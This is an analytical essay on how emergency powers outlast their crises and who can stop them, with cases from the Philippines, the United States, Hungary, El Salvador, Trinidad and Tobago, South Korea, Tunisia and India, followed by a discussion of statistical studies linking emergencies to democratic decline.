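Philippine presidents have had easier substitutes for martial law, just as governments could use antidumping rules instead of the trade escape clause. The first sentence of section 18 lets the president call out the armed forces against "lawless violence", with no time limit and no duty to report to Congress. Arroyo used this power when she declared a state of national emergency in February 2006. Police raided a newspaper and arrested critics without warrants. The Supreme Court held those acts unconstitutional but upheld her power to call out the troops. Trivino and Pulma, writing in the *Philippine Law Journal* about twenty years after Marcos fell, examined the claim that the country was under de facto martial law. They feared an open-ended emergency in which the government loses the will to return to normal rule and the people get used to authoritarian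 habits.

Duterte's campaign against drugs is a stronger example. It began almost a year before he declared martial law in Mindanao, covered the whole country, and needed no emergency clause. Police acknowledged killing more than 6,000 people in their operations. Duterte also declared a nationwide state of emergency over lawless violence in September 2016, with no end date.

Ordinary legislation can allow longer detention without charge than the constitution's emergency clause does. When a president suspends habeas corpus under section 18, the authorities must charge a detainee within three days or release him. The Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020 lets them hold a suspect without charge for up to 24 days, with no declaration of martial law. The Supreme Court upheld that provision in 2021.

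## How temporary emergencies become permanent

Congress kept extending martial law in Mindanao, so Duterte never had to break the 60-day limit. A time limit only forces somebody to decide again whether the emergency should continue. It protects a constitution if that person might still refuse, even after approving many extensions.

### Why each renewal is easier than the last

Emergency powers usually still seem strange at the first renewal, and officials have to explain why ordinary law is not enough. By the tenth renewal, they can reuse the previous explanation. Reviewers are likely to ask what has changed since last time, which is easier to answer than whether there is an emergency at all.

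While an emergency lasts, people come to depend on the powers it grants. Agencies build programmes on them, businesses plan around them, and ministers stop asking parliament for laws because they can issue decrees instead. Before the emergency can end, someone has to replace whatever depends on those powers, which may take longer than the deadline allows.

Ending an emergency also looks risky to the person who must decide. Suppose a president is 99 percent sure that a threat has passed, but being blamed for an attack after letting the powers lapse would be 1,000 times as bad for him as renewing them. On average, letting them lapse is then 10 times as bad for him as renewing, so he will renew. He would do the same if he were 99.8 percent sure. Most of the harm from his caution falls on the people living under the restrictions.

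Finally, governments find new uses for the powers. A president with a new aim can often pursue it under an existing emergency more easily than he can get a law passed. Each new use gives more people something to lose if the emergency ends.

### The National Emergencies Act

American presidents get most of their emergency powers from ordinary statutes, which they activate by declaring a national emergency. Until the 1970s these declarations had no general expiry date. A Senate committee set out to study the emergency Truman had declared in 1950 during the Korean War, the only one it knew about, and found that four were in force. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com.

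The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set three limits on new ones:

- An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and tells Congress, in the 90 days before.
- Every six months each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it, in the words of the official text on GovInfo.
- Congress could end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature.

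Congress neglected the six-month reviews almost from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Frank Church, who had helped design the act, reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The report found no public record of another such discussion until 2005. Both houses now treat the provision as permitting a vote rather than requiring one.

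The Supreme Court removed the third limit in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had overruled a decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country. The court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by such a "legislative veto", because the Constitution requires it to submit such changes to the president, as it does bills. In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

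Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference because Congress and a determined president would reach an impasse under either procedure. But a majority in each house won that impasse under the old procedure, whereas the president now wins if he keeps 34 senators or 146 representatives when everyone votes. Ending an emergency against his will therefore takes the same majorities in Congress as proposing a constitutional amendment.

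In 2019, Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to obtain money for a wall that Congress had largely refused to fund. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Six months later, both houses passed another resolution to end the emergency. Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him.

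By early 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one had become law. That resolution, which Biden signed in April 2023, ended the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it.

Both parties have also used House majorities to disable the act's fast-track procedure, which is meant to stop leaders from blocking a vote on a resolution to end an emergency. Democrats did so for the border emergency in 2019, after bringing their own resolution to the floor by another route, and for the COVID-19 emergency in 2021. In March 2025, Republicans protected Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China by resolving that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day under the act's deadlines.

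### The emergency declared after 11 September

George W. Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001, three days after the September 11 attacks. This let him call up reservists and waive some limits on the size and staffing of the armed forces. Truthout reported that Trump's renewal of the emergency in September 2026 was the 25th annual renewal in a row. His whole justification for the previous renewal, in the Federal Register's *Notice of August 29, 2025*, was that "the terrorist threat continues". He gave Congress the same reason in almost the same words in *House Document 119-88*.

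Other notices follow a similar formula. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued a 2018 emergency over foreign interference in elections. It was the eighth renewal, and Trump certified that the threat was still "unusual and extraordinary".

The 2001 emergency has also acquired new purposes. In October 2017, when the Air Force was short of pilots, Trump expanded it so the armed forces could recall more retired officers. A companion emergency, declared nine days after the first, lets the government freeze the assets of suspected terrorists and their supporters. Julie Myers Wood, who worked on these powers at the Treasury under Bush, wrote recently that nobody decided they should be permanent. They continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". She added that nobody had written them with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind.

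The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 90 declarations up to January 2026. The oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979, and presidents have renewed it ever since. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but Trump continued it as usual. One emergency, over Russian uranium, expired under the anniversary rule in 2013, but Obama had already declared a new one that protected the same property.

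Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, and some of the threats behind them have lasted for decades. Few have done much to weaken American democracy. But Congress could have written permanent sanctions laws with limits suited to permanent use. Instead, presidents have continuously used a broad power meant for crises, and in 2025 Trump put it to a much larger use.

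### Emergency tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president control trade and freeze property after he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. In early 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods, citing illegal drugs. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He cited trade deficits that he called "large and persistent", but a persistent deficit is hard to describe as unusual. The total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent.

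Congress's other tariff laws were harder to use. One caps a temporary surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days, and others require investigations or hearings. The emergency law, IEEPA, had no tariff cap and required no hearing, so a president who interpreted it as authorizing tariffs could avoid all those conditions.

On 12 January 2026, Trump continued several emergencies for another year. The Federal Register's *Notice of January 12, 2026* (2026) covers the southern border and drug cartels. AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) lists the three orders behind the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China among the continued emergencies. The Supreme Court had heard arguments on the tariffs two months earlier.

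On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in a list of powers that doesn't mention tariffs or duties. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's nearly fifty years.

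Chief Justice John Roberts went further in a passage that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. He wrote that, on the government's view, the president could impose unlimited tariffs by making a declaration that no court could review, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop them. He also quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The three other justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

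The ruling was a serious defeat for the president, but it came about a year after the first tariffs. By then, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*, the government had collected more than $200 billion, and the court gave no guidance on refunds. The court decided only what the emergency power includes and did not consider whether drugs or trade deficits amounted to an emergency, so the emergency declarations survived. The same day, Trump turned to the law with the 150-day limit, so on tariffs the court did push him back to a power with a real deadline.

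Declaring an emergency remains easy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced another on 26 August 2026, over the security of the bulk-power system (the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply the country's electricity). Trump had declared an emergency on the same subject in 2020.

### Hungary from 2020 to 2026

Hungary's constitution limited emergency decrees to 15 days unless parliament authorized the government to extend them. On 30 March 2020, parliament voted 137 to 53 to authorize extensions in advance for all of Viktor Orbán's pandemic decrees until the emergency ended, and the government decided when it ended. Parliament could withdraw its authorization, but Orbán's alliance held two-thirds of the seats.

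The law drew strong criticism abroad, and the government ended the emergency that June. It declared another in November, this time with parliamentary authorizations for fixed periods. The fixed periods made little difference to how long the emergency lasted, and the country remained under emergency rule until 1 June 2022.

On 24 May 2022, a week before that emergency ended, Hungary's parliament added war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country to the constitutional grounds for a "state of danger". Orbán's government declared one over Ukraine the same day. The declaration could last 30 days, after which the government needed parliament's permission to extend it. Parliament came to grant 180 days at a time, most recently in autumn 2025.

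The Hungarian news site Infostart counted more than 170 decrees that cited the war, on subjects including fuel prices, shop margins, farmers' debts, the advertising tax and the management of juvenile institutions. The war affected fuel prices, but its connection to the advertising tax is hard to see.

Péter Magyar's Tisza Party defeated Orbán in the election of 12 April 2026. Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger until 31 May to allow time to change the laws, but it did not. Instead, at its first sitting on 9 May, the new parliament turned many of the decrees into statute through a law which took effect when the state of danger ended on 14 May.

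The new law kept the price caps on petrol and diesel and the limits on retail margins. Some farmers' loan holidays run until November 2026 and others until June 2027, and the advertising tax stays at zero indefinitely. Magyar had strong political reasons to end his opponent's emergency quickly, but he asked to extend it because farmers and others had come to rely on the decrees. Putting the rules into statute is an improvement, since the government can no longer change them alone. But deputies cannot properly examine each decree when they have to approve four years of them in a few days.

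### El Salvador's monthly votes

El Salvador has one of the world's shortest renewal periods for emergencies. After gangs killed 87 people between 25 and 27 March 2022, the Legislative Assembly declared a 30-day emergency at President Nayib Bukele's request. It suspended detainees' rights to a lawyer and to know why they were arrested, and it let the police hold people for 15 days instead of three before taking them to a judge. The constitution requires three-quarters of all deputies to approve the longer detention. The first decree received 67 of 84 votes, four more than needed.

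El Salvador's assembly had renewed the state of emergency about 45 times by the end of 2025. A 2023 reform cut the assembly to 60 seats, and Bukele's party and its allies have held 57 of them since the 2024 election. The renewals typically pass with all 57 of their votes, although only 45 are needed.

By then the authorities had detained about 90,000 people, in a country of some six million. Bukele has acknowledged that about 8,000 of those arrested were innocent and said the government had released them. Human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody.

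Official figures show 1,147 homicides in 2021, 114 in 2024 and 82 in 2025, excluding people killed by the police. Homicides had already fallen by about four-fifths between 2015 and 2021. The US Treasury attributed part of that earlier decline to a secret truce between officials and the gangs, which the government denies. Even so, the mass arrests very probably broke the gangs' hold on daily life, and Salvadorans are grateful for it. Polls regularly put Bukele's approval above 80 percent and find large majorities in favour of the emergency.

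This success means the government can almost always find grounds to extend the emergency. It justified the first decree by the number of murders and justifies renewals by the danger that murders will return, so either a rise or a fall in killings can support another extension. Ending the emergency would also force the authorities to deal with tens of thousands of prisoners under ordinary rules. In August 2025 the assembly instead gave prosecutors up to two more years to prepare mass trials.

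The renewals reflect what most voters want. But Bukele's allies had replaced the judges of the constitutional court in May 2021, before the emergency began, and the new judges allowed him to run for immediate re-election despite a constitutional ban. He won in February 2024, during the emergency, with about 85 percent of the vote. In July 2025 the assembly abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3. He probably had enough support to do all this without emergency powers, so the case is weak evidence that he needed them, although the powers did make it riskier to organize against him.

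### Trinidad and Tobago's six-month limit

Trinidad and Tobago has also used emergencies against gangs, but its governments can lose elections. One party declared an emergency in December 2024 and lost power the following April. Its rival declared another in July 2025 and a third in March 2026. The emergency powers include arrests and searches without a warrant.

An emergency there lasts up to 15 days at first. The House of Representatives can then extend it by a simple majority, for no more than three months at a time and six months in total. Any further extension needs three-fifths of all members in both the House and the Senate, where independent senators can decide the vote.

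On 13 March 2026, Trinidad and Tobago's House of Representatives voted 26 to 12 to extend the state of emergency by three months, according to AP's *Trinidad and Tobago Extends State of Emergency for 3 Months over Crime* (2026). The opposition accused the government of failing to control crime, but the governing party had won 26 of the 41 seats and could pass the extension alone. By then the country had spent about 10 of the previous 14 months under an emergency.

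The six-month limit had more effect than the debate. The July emergency ended on 31 January 2026, when the government had used up the extensions it could get by simple majority, and it declared the next emergency about a month later. The new declaration restarted the six-month limit, so the government could again get extensions from the House alone.

In June the government announced that it would seek to extend the state of emergency by another three months. The Trinidad Tribune's *State of Emergency to be extended* quotes the government as saying that all three emergencies "were associated with meaningful disruptions" in data on security threats. As in El Salvador, ministers used the powers' apparent success as a reason to keep them.

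### Which renewals were real tests

Requiring renewal limits emergency powers only if someone outside the government's control can refuse it and the refusal ends the powers. The American renewal notices don't meet this standard because the president issues them himself. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end an emergency, but its majorities were too small to override the president's vetoes.

Although El Salvador's procedure looks much stricter, with a public vote every month and a three-quarters requirement, the chance of the assembly refusing a renewal must have been far below one in ten. At one in ten, with each vote independent of the others, the chance of 45 approvals in a row would have been 0.9 to the power of 45, or less than 1 percent. A 15-day limit would hardly have made refusal more likely. Hungary's renewals were formalities too, because Orbán's own deputies could supply every vote.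 Unlike Germans when the one-party Reichstag renewed the Enabling Act, Hungarian voters could still replace those deputies, and the election of April 2026 provided the check that the renewal votes had not.

Trinidad and Tobago's House votes were formalities as well, even with a real opposition in the chamber. The three-fifths rule was harder to satisfy because the government would have needed votes from senators it did not control. The government instead let the emergency lapse, then avoided the rule by declaring a new emergency.

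## Who can stop an emergency: parliaments, courts and officials

A vote on renewing an emergency comes too late to stop a ruler who plans to arrest his opponents on the first night. Someone has to end the emergency soon after it begins, perhaps with soldiers already inside parliament. In December 2024, South Korea's parliament voted to end an emergency within three hours of its declaration. Tunisia's parliament could not end one in 2021, and India's chose not to in 1975.

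### Seoul, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, was cutting his budget and had brought 22 impeachment motions against officials. Yoon accused it of paralysing the government and sheltering "anti-state forces".

Article 77 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 1987) lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency that requires the use of troops. If a majority of all members of the Assembly ask him to lift it, he "shall comply". He cannot veto the request and, unlike the Weimar president, he cannot dissolve parliament. A quarter of the members can call a special session, but none was needed that night because the regular session was still running. During a session, the authorities may not arrest a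 member without the Assembly's consent unless they catch him committing a crime.

About an hour after the speech, the new martial law commander issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. In *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea*, the legal scholar Yoomin Won explains that this was unlawful because Article 77 lets martial law affect warrants, certain freedoms and the powers of the executive and the courts, but does not mention the legislature. The ban also threatened the members' immunity. If political activity was a crime, soldiers could claim to have caught a member in the act when he came to vote.

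About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly. They let members in for roughly half an hour, then closed the gates again after the decree. Some members, including the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the walls, and others never got in. Around midnight, more than 200 soldiers landed by helicopter. Staff barricaded the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers when they broke in through second-floor windows at about 12:45 a.m. At 1:01 a.m., the 190 members present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. Soldiers began leaving soon afterwards, but Yoon did not announce that he would comply until 4:27 a.m.

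### What the text did and what people did

Lifting martial law depended on the low threshold in Article 77, a simple majority of the Assembly's 300 members. Removing a president takes two-thirds, and at that threshold the 190 votes would have been ten too few. Even with a simple majority, the motion would have fallen one vote short if the police had kept out 40 more members.

The rule was also simple enough to serve as a focal point. Members and citizens knew within minutes where to go and what had to happen there. But the constitution had no practical protection against a blockade. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote to public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police", in the translation published as Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

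The court found that Yoon had told the special warfare commander to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members arrived to vote. He also called the national police chief six times. The defence minister wanted a military intelligence commander to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Speaker and the party leaders. But the soldiers never cleared the chamber. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command later testified that he had been ordered to remove lawmakers and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

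The police and soldiers obeyed slowly and incompletely rather than mutinying. The police imposed the blockade and the soldiers broke in, but they hesitated, mainly over using force against members. This gave the Assembly time that machines carrying out the same orders might not have given it. Some of the restraint may also have come from the planners. When a criminal court later sentenced Yoon, it treated efforts to limit live ammunition and direct physical force as mitigating factors.

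Yoon made the Assembly's task easier by announcing martial law before he had detained anyone, whereas Marcos had waited until his opponents were in custody. The lack of a visible crisis in South Korea also helped, because hardly anyone had to weigh the danger of ending martial law against the danger of keeping it.

Yoon may have tried to create such a crisis. In December 2026 an appeals court found that he had ordered drone flights over North Korea in October 2024 to provoke a response and so prepare the conditions for martial law, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. Yoon says the flights were a legitimate response to North Korean provocations. If North Korea had retaliated, the Assembly would still have had the legal power to end martial law, but members of Yoon's party might have stayed away and soldiers might have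 hesitated less.

### The penalties that followed

Removing Yoon took much longer than stopping him. Most of his party walked out of the first impeachment vote on 7 December, and the second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than necessary. The Constitutional Court then had only six of its nine judges, and six had to agree to remove him, so a single judge could have kept him in office. When the court ruled on 4 April 2025, it had eight judges, and all of them voted to remove him.

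Yoon argued that he had declared martial law only to warn the public about the opposition. The court rejected this, saying that martial law requires "an actual crisis that cannot be managed by police power alone" (quoted in Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). The court also found that Yoon had briefly explained his plan to the prime minister and nine other cabinet members but had given them no chance to state their opinions. The proclamation also lacked their countersignatures, which the constitution requires. The need for cabinet consent did not stop Yoon because he was willing to proceed without it.

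On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (The Dong-Ilbo, 2026) quotes the court's central point that martial law may not infringe the Assembly's authority, so declaring it to do so can be insurrection even if it looks like the use of a constitutional power. The former defence minister received 30 years. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* notes that the court acquitted two other defendants because the evidence did not show that they shared the unconstitutional aim.

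Yoon's appeal is pending, with a ruling due in January 2027. In the drone case, the appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, and he plans to appeal again. The Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) describes that case as the first of his martial law cases to reach the court.

The convictions of officials may deter future abuse more than Yoon's sentence. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years over martial law* (2026) reports that the former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, received nine years for two instructions. He had the official responsible for exit bans called in to work, and he told the head of the prison service to check how much room the prisons had. The court inferred from his career that he must have known martial law was unconstitutional.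 A future minister given similar orders will have to consider that even preparing to carry them out could send him to prison.

### Attempts to repair Article 77

In July 2025 South Korea amended its Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval and to forbid anyone from obstructing its members (International IDEA, *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach*, 2025). Blocking the vote was already unconstitutional, but a soldier at the gate can apply the new rule without interpreting Article 77.

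Woo wanted to go further, arguing that a power only to lift martial law gives a president a reason to besiege the Assembly and arrest its Speaker (Lee, 2026, *Assembly speaker vows to reform 'outdated' Constitution with local election referendum*). Under a draft amendment that six parties supported, martial law would have ended if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours, so a blockade that prevented a vote would have caused it to expire.

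This would be an improvement, but 48 hours is long enough for mass arrests, so the Assembly would still need to be able to vote on the first night. The draft failed in May 2026 when Yoon's former party boycotted one vote and threatened to filibuster the next. It needed the votes of 191 of the 286 members, according to the Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. In November a new Speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, said the Assembly would lead another attempt to revise the constitution. He also ruled out a consecutive term for the sitting president, according to Park (2026) in *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*.

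### Tunisia's missing court

Tunisia's 2014 constitution protected parliament well on paper. Article 80 let the president take exceptional measures against an imminent danger to the country after consulting the prime minister and the speaker. Parliament would then stay in continuous session, and the president could not dissolve it. After 30 days, the speaker or any 30 members could ask the Constitutional Court whether the exceptional circumstances still existed, and the court had to rule publicly within 15 days.

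By 2021 Tunisia had still not set up its Constitutional Court, although the constitution required one within a year of the 2014 elections. Parliament had to elect four of the 12 judges by a two-thirds majority, and the parties had agreed on only one. That spring parliament tried to lower the requirement to three-fifths, but President Kais Saied refused to sign the law because the deadline for creating the court had passed.

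On 25 July 2021, after protests over the economy and the pandemic, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, invoked Article 80 of the constitution. He dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for 30 days and lifted its members' immunity. The suspension contradicted Article 80, which required parliament to remain in session. When the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, went to the building that night, soldiers kept him out. Many Tunisians blamed parliament for years of deadlock, and crowds celebrated in the streets.

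Under Article 80, parliament could meet but could not vote to end the measures, as the parliament in Seoul had done. That decision belonged to the court, and impeaching the president also required the court's judgment. Because the court did not exist, neither remedy was available.

In August Saied extended the suspension indefinitely. In September he gave himself the power to legislate by decree, barred legal challenges to those decrees, and set aside every part of the constitution that conflicted with them. He also abolished the temporary body that had been reviewing bills while there was no Constitutional Court.

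Deputies met online on 30 March 2022, and 116 of the 217 voted publicly to cancel Saied's measures. He dissolved parliament the same day, and the authorities began investigating those who had taken part. Even with a majority, the vote had no clear legal effect under Article 80, and by then Saied had been ruling alone for eight months.

Saied put a new constitution to a referendum in July 2022. About 95 percent voted yes, but only around 30 percent of registered voters took part. The new text kept exceptional powers and removed the Constitutional Court's review of them. In September 2022 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Tunisia to return to constitutional democracy and set up a Constitutional Court within two years. The order came 14 months after Saied suspended parliament, and the judges had no way to enforce it.

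### India from 1975 to 1977

India had both a functioning parliament and an established Supreme Court. Article 352 of its constitution allowed the president, on the government's advice, to declare an emergency over war, external aggression or "internal disturbance". The emergency lapsed after two months unless both houses of parliament approved it. If they did, it could last until the government chose to end it.

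On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and cancelled her election to parliament. The Supreme Court let her stay in office while she appealed, but barred her from voting in parliament. Late on 25 June the president signed an emergency proclamation at her request. Overnight the police arrested opposition leaders, and the authorities cut the electricity to many of Delhi's newspapers. The cabinet learned of the proclamation the next morning. The official inquiry under Justice J. C. Shah later counted about 110,000 detentions during the Emergency.

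When parliament met in July, with several of its members in jail, the lower house approved the Emergency by 336 votes to 59. Gandhi's Congress party had a large majority even without the arrests, so parliament could have stopped her only if many Congress members had rebelled.

Parliament then used constitutional amendments to weaken the courts:

- The 38th Amendment stopped judges from reviewing emergency proclamations.
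- The 39th put the prime minister's election beyond their reach, one day before the Supreme Court was due to hear Gandhi's appeal. The court later struck down the main provision but upheld her election under laws that parliament had changed retroactively.
- The 42nd, passed in 1976, tried to protect all constitutional amendments from review and lengthened parliament's term from five years to six.

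The government had also suspended the right to ask a court to enforce the constitutional guarantees of life and personal liberty. Nine high courts held that they could still check whether a detention complied with the detention law. In *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, decided on 28 April 1976, the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one. It held that detainees could not use habeas corpus to challenge their detention while the suspension was in force. The attorney general had accepted during the hearing that, on this view, courts could do nothing even if a policeman killed someone out of personal spite.

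Justice H. R. Khanna, the only dissenter, argued that the state had no power to take life or liberty without legal authority, whether or not the constitution listed those rights. In January 1977 the government passed him over for chief justice, and he resigned. It had already passed over three judges in 1973 to appoint A. N. Ray, who presided in *ADM Jabalpur*. The judges who heard that case therefore knew that the government was willing to punish independence, though fear for their careers may not explain the majority's votes. The Supreme Court did not formally overrule the decision until 2017.

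Gandhi unexpectedly called an election in January 1977. Historians disagree about why, though she may have believed reports that she would win. Parliament had postponed the election twice, so she could probably have delayed it again. She lost in March, and her government revoked the Emergency before leaving office. Voters were able to end the Emergency only because she called the election and accepted the result.

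### How the 44th Amendment changed India's emergency clause

India's new parliament rewrote Article 352 in 1978, making an emergency harder to start and easier to stop. "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground for declaring one, and the president now needs the cabinet's advice in writing. Both houses must approve the emergency within one month, each by a majority of all its members and two-thirds of those voting, and must renew their approval every six months. The lower house can end the emergency at any time by a simple majority. One-tenth of its members, now 55, can force a special sitting on the question within 14 days. The amendment also removed the ban on judicial review and ensured that no future emergency could suspend the right to enforce the guarantees of life and liberty.

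No Indian government has declared a national emergency since, so nobody has tested these safeguards. The prime minister can still avoid a vote to end an emergency by having the lower house dissolved first. An emergency that the upper house has approved then continues until 30 days after the new lower house first sits. Members also have no immunity from preventive detention, so a government could arrest some of those who might demand the special sitting.

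### Conditions for a working stop

| | South Korea, 2024 | Tunisia, 2021 | India, 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could end the emergency? | A majority of the Assembly | The Constitutional Court, if asked | Either house, by refusing approval; later only the government |
| Could they act? | Yes, despite a blockade | No, the court did not exist | Yes, but some members were in jail |
| Did they want to? | Yes | Unknown | No, the ruling party had a large majority |
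| How far did security forces obey the executive? | Slowly and incompletely | Fully enough to close parliament | Fully |
| What happened? | A vote stopped it the same night | The president replaced the constitution | The government ended it after losing an election |

Parliament is usually the best body to stop an emergency on the first night, because it can act without a plaintiff, evidence or written reasons. Courts are slower. South Korea's Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule, and India's Supreme Court took ten months to decide against the detainees. Courts are more useful for punishing abuse afterwards, and for protecting people when parliament supports the government. But judges may fail at this too, as India's did, especially if the government controls their careers.

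The body that can end the emergency must already exist and be able to meet without the executive's permission. The executive must have no power to dissolve it or to arrest its members for breaking emergency decrees. Tunisia's constitution prohibited dissolving parliament during an emergency, but soldiers could still lock the building. Drafters should provide for a second meeting place or a remote vote, and for someone to preside if the speaker is in custody.

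Parliament should be able to end an emergency by a simple majority in a single public vote, because officials and citizens can recognize the result at once. This rule does not help when the majority supports the ruler, as it did in India. Giving a minority the power to end an emergency would solve that problem, but it could leave the country defenceless in a real emergency. Letting a minority force a debate and a recorded vote, as India now does, is a safer but weaker check.

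Soldiers and officials also have to learn of the vote and act on it. In Seoul they could watch it live, and many left without waiting for Yoon. But Article 77 required only the president to comply, so martial law formally continued for another three and a half hours. A better clause would end the powers as soon as the vote passed and forbid anyone to carry out orders that depended on those powers. Officials would then know their authority had ended, even if the president refused to say so.

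## What the statistics show about emergencies and democratic decline

The emergencies in Seoul, Tunis and Delhi became famous because leaders abused them. To find out how risky an ordinary emergency is, researchers also have to include the ones that ended without abuse, and compare the whole set with years in which nobody declared an emergency.

### The estimate and how it changed

In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They say nobody had tested this link before. Erosion here means autocratization, a decline in a regime's democratic attributes. A country can decline in this sense and still be a democracy.

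The revised version of April 2020, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), puts the figure at 75 percent, 16 points higher than the earlier version. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the increase probably comes from different coding or a different model, though neither abstract explains it. The 75 percent figure is the better one to cite because the journal *Comparative Politics* accepted the revised paper. Still, the estimate must depend a good deal on the researchers' choices if it can change this much while the sample's size and period stay the same.

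They also changed how they described the result. The first abstract compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also speed up its decline. The second dropped the comparison and said the evidence "strongly suggests" that emergencies circumvent democratic processes in ways that might lead to decline. The difference matters for drafting, because a tighter emergency clause will do little good if emergencies are only a symptom.

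The 75 percent is a relative increase. If 4 in 100 democracies eroded in a year without an emergency, about 7 in 100 would erode in a year with one. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney warned that the border emergency of 2019 had put the United States in "the bad company of eroding democracies". But the 75 percent is an average that mixes American sanctions emergencies with martial law, so it probably overstates the risk of the first and understates the risk of the second.

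### How harmless emergencies could produce the same figure

Wars, uprisings and economic collapses can damage a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency, and they also make a declaration more likely. The following invented figures cover 800 country-years (one country observed for one year). In this example, democracies decline twice as often in a crisis as outside one, and declaring an emergency has no effect.

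| Situation | Country-years | Declines | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm, no emergency | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| Crisis, no emergency | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Crisis, emergency declared | 100 | 8 | 8% |

A researcher who ignores the crises will find a decline in 8 percent of the years with an emergency and in about 4.6 percent (32 of 700) of the years without one. Democracies then appear exactly 75 percent more likely to decline under an emergency, although the emergencies had no effect.

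Comparing only the crisis years would solve this problem, but leaders also differ in what they want. Suppose would-be autocrats govern in 40 of the 200 crisis years and ordinary leaders in the other 160. Would-be autocrats damage democracy in 30 percent of their years and ordinary leaders in 2.5 percent, whether or not they declare an emergency. The would-be autocrats declare one in 30 of their 40 years, and the ordinary leaders in 80 of their 160. Declines then follow in 11 of the 110 years with an emergency (10 percent) and in 5 of the 90 without (5.6 percent). The declarations still have no effect. The rates differ only because would-be autocrats declare emergencies more often, and a study can't adjust for that directly because no dataset records leaders' intentions.

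The bias can also make emergencies look safer than they are. A ruler who already controls the courts and parliament may not need to declare one, so the damage he does counts as democratic decline without an emergency.

### Separating emergencies by cause

One way to reduce the problem is to look at emergencies that politicians did not cause. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* treats natural disasters as independent of government policy, whereas terrorism and domestic turmoil depend heavily on what governments do. For example, a president who wants more power can provoke a riot.

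*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) studied 170 countries between 1960 and 2019, using ratings by country experts from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem). Its model compares each country with its own average, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and adjusts for worldwide changes from year to year. It cannot remove the effect of a dangerous leader who has just taken office.

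They found that democratic institutions got worse when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change with emergencies over terrorism, and mostly improved with emergencies over natural disasters. They give only the direction of the first two results, not the size. Their sample also includes dictatorships, so their study is not a repeat of Lührmann and Rooney's test.

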